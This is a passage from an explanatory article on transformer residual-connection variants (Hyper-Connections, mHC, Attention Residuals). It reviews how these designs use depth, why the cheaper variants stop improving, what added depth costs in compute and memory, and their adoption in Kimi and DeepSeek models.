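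These results support the idea that late layers in HC and Full AttnRes depend more on one another. But HC has lower loss than Full AttnRes and fewer strong pairs, so the scores don't rank models by quality. The size of the differences may also depend on the thresholds.

There is a further problem with the causal score and with the angular distance between layers, which Wang and colleagues also report. Both compare states of the model, but a "state" isn't the same thing in every design:

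- In Pre-LN, it is the residual stream.
- In HC and mHC, it is all four streams joined end to end.
- In AttnRes, it is the weighted mixture of earlier outputs.

If a layer in a Pre-LN model writes nothing, the states before and after it are identical. In Full AttnRes, they can differ even then, because the mixture before the layer might consist mostly of one earlier output and the mixture after it mostly of another. If those outputs are at right angles, the angular distance between the mixtures is close to 0.5. The large, uneven changes between layers that Wang and colleagues found in AttnRes may therefore partly reflect changes in the mixture. Such changes would also count towards the "update" in the causal score.

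The permutation score is better evidence because it uses only the loss, but it is also ambiguous. The weights for reading earlier outputs are suited to a particular position in the model, so swapping layers may raise the loss by disrupting the connections between layers rather than the computation within them.

Wang and colleagues also removed single layers and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy. In both Pre-LN and HC, removing the first layer reduced accuracy the most, and removing most later layers reduced it little. HC therefore gains from depth without depending much more than Pre-LN on any single late layer, though ARC-Easy is a coarse test for models this small. Full AttnRes was sensitive to removal across more of its layers, especially the first and last.

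Under the logit lens, Pre-LN's intermediate predictions steadily approach the final one. HC's do too, but they stay further away for longer. In Full AttnRes, they sometimes move away from the final prediction again. This fits a model that retrieves different earlier outputs at different depths, but the lens is also harder to interpret here because what it decodes depends on the next sublayer's reading weights.

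### Why the cheaper variants stop improving

Block AttnRes keeps the basic idea of Full AttnRes, and mHC keeps that of HC, but neither benefits consistently from depth. Wang and colleagues found a different possible cause for each.

In Block AttnRes, the early sublayers give almost no weight to the running sum of their own block. Until the model has saved a finished block, the only other source is the token's initial vector, so each early sublayer reads mostly that vector and uses almost nothing that the layers just below it have computed.

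Wang and colleagues call this a "dead segment", but its layers may still be useful because their outputs enter the block's sum, which later layers can read. However, the layers in the segment can't build on one another. If the first eight of 32 layers don't use one another's outputs, the longest possible chain of dependent layers is 25.

The reported segment length is hard to reconcile with the design. Wang and colleagues report 2, 5 and 8 layers for models with 16, 24 and 32 layers, but with eight blocks, the first block ends after 2, 3 and 4 layers. Either the deeper models continue to ignore the running sum after saving their first block, or the segment is shorter than reported. If it covers four layers in the 32-layer model, it takes up an eighth of that model rather than a quarter.

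Longer blocks probably explain little of the 0.015 rise in loss between 20 and 32 layers in DepthBench. Because the number of blocks stayed at eight, each block grew from five sublayers to eight. But when the Kimi Team increased the block size from four sublayers to eight, the loss rose only from 1.746 to 1.748.

The segment may also depend on the implementation. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) describes a released version of Block AttnRes that adds a learned bias to the score of the running sum. A positive bias would give the current block more weight from the start. Wang and colleagues don't mention such a bias, so their result may not apply to every Block AttnRes model.

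The streams in mHC become too similar. Each mixing step brings them closer to their average, as in the example where the difference between two streams halved. After many steps, all the streams carry nearly the same older content, so a late layer can no longer retrieve a particular earlier result by choosing which stream to read. New outputs can still differ between streams for a while.

Wang and colleagues measured this by multiplying all the mixing matrices in a model and calculating the product's effective rank. With four streams, this rank can run from 1, where the product merges them into one, to 4, where it keeps them fully distinct. The rank was 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 for HC. Each stream initially took only about 0.03% of its content from each of the others per sublayer, so the merging developed during training.

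This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it by preventing the merging and retraining the model. How much mixing matters is also unclear. When Xie and colleagues added the parts of HC one at a time, mixing between streams accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss, but they added it first, and its share might have been smaller in another order. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites other experiments in which models without mixing kept most of their quality. If that holds in deep, narrow models, removing the mixing might keep the streams distinct with little loss of quality.

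### What depth costs

Deeper models need more compute and memory to run, even with the same number of parameters. The number of parameters in the layers grows with L · d², but the compute for attention between tokens and the memory for keys and values grow with L · d. L · d is 19,456 for 16 layers of width 1,216 and 44,800 for 70 layers of width 640, so the deeper model needs 2.3 times as much memory for keys and values.

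Wang and colleagues calculated that reading a 4,096-token prompt takes about 3.0 trillion operations in the shallowest models and 4.4 trillion in the deepest. By their formula for Pre-LN, attention between tokens accounts for a little over 60% of the increase, and most of the rest comes from the larger share of parameters in the layers. The gap would widen with longer prompts.

Measured GPU time rose faster than the operation count because a deep, narrow model runs many small operations in sequence, which leaves more of the hardware idle. HC took the most time, although its connections add less than 1% to the operation count at 70 layers. Full AttnRes needed the most memory.

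Moving data is a large part of this overhead. The Kimi Team estimates that in a typical large model, ordinary residual connections read or write 3d numbers per token at each sublayer, compared with 5.5d for Block AttnRes, 24d for Full AttnRes and 34d for mHC. These differences help explain why developers use Block AttnRes, despite its higher loss in the Kimi Team's tests.

Giving all layers the same width may also be wasteful. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) made the first and last layers wide and those between them narrower, with the narrowest about three quarters of the way up. In a 40-layer model with 2 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.751 to 2.726 and reduced the memory for keys and values by 11%. The upper-middle layers apparently need less width than the ones near the output, which fits the evidence that late layers contribute less,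 except for the last ones.

### Adoption in released models

Two leading Chinese developers have adopted these designs. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists attention residuals among the model's main changes. It reports a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2, but this covers all the changes together, including new attention sublayers, a new expert design and better training data. According to Raschka's summary of the report in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, attention residuals alone gave small but consistent improvements in loss and test results, and added about 4% overhead in training and 2% in use.

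The Kimi Team had earlier compared Block AttnRes with Pre-LN in a 27-layer model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Block AttnRes scored 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.9% for Pre-LN. The gain on GSM8K was smaller, from 81.7% to 82.4%. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another large model, says that in tests at 5 to 15 billion parameters, Block AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised the English GSM8K score by 4.9 points.

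DeepSeek chose mHC for both of its V4 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training with plain HC was often numerically unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. The company introduced mHC together with a new attention design and a new optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), so the models' performance doesn't show how much mHC contributed.

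Both developers therefore use the variants that showed no consistent benefit from added depth in DepthBench. Both variants did well at moderate depths, so they can still be reasonable choices.
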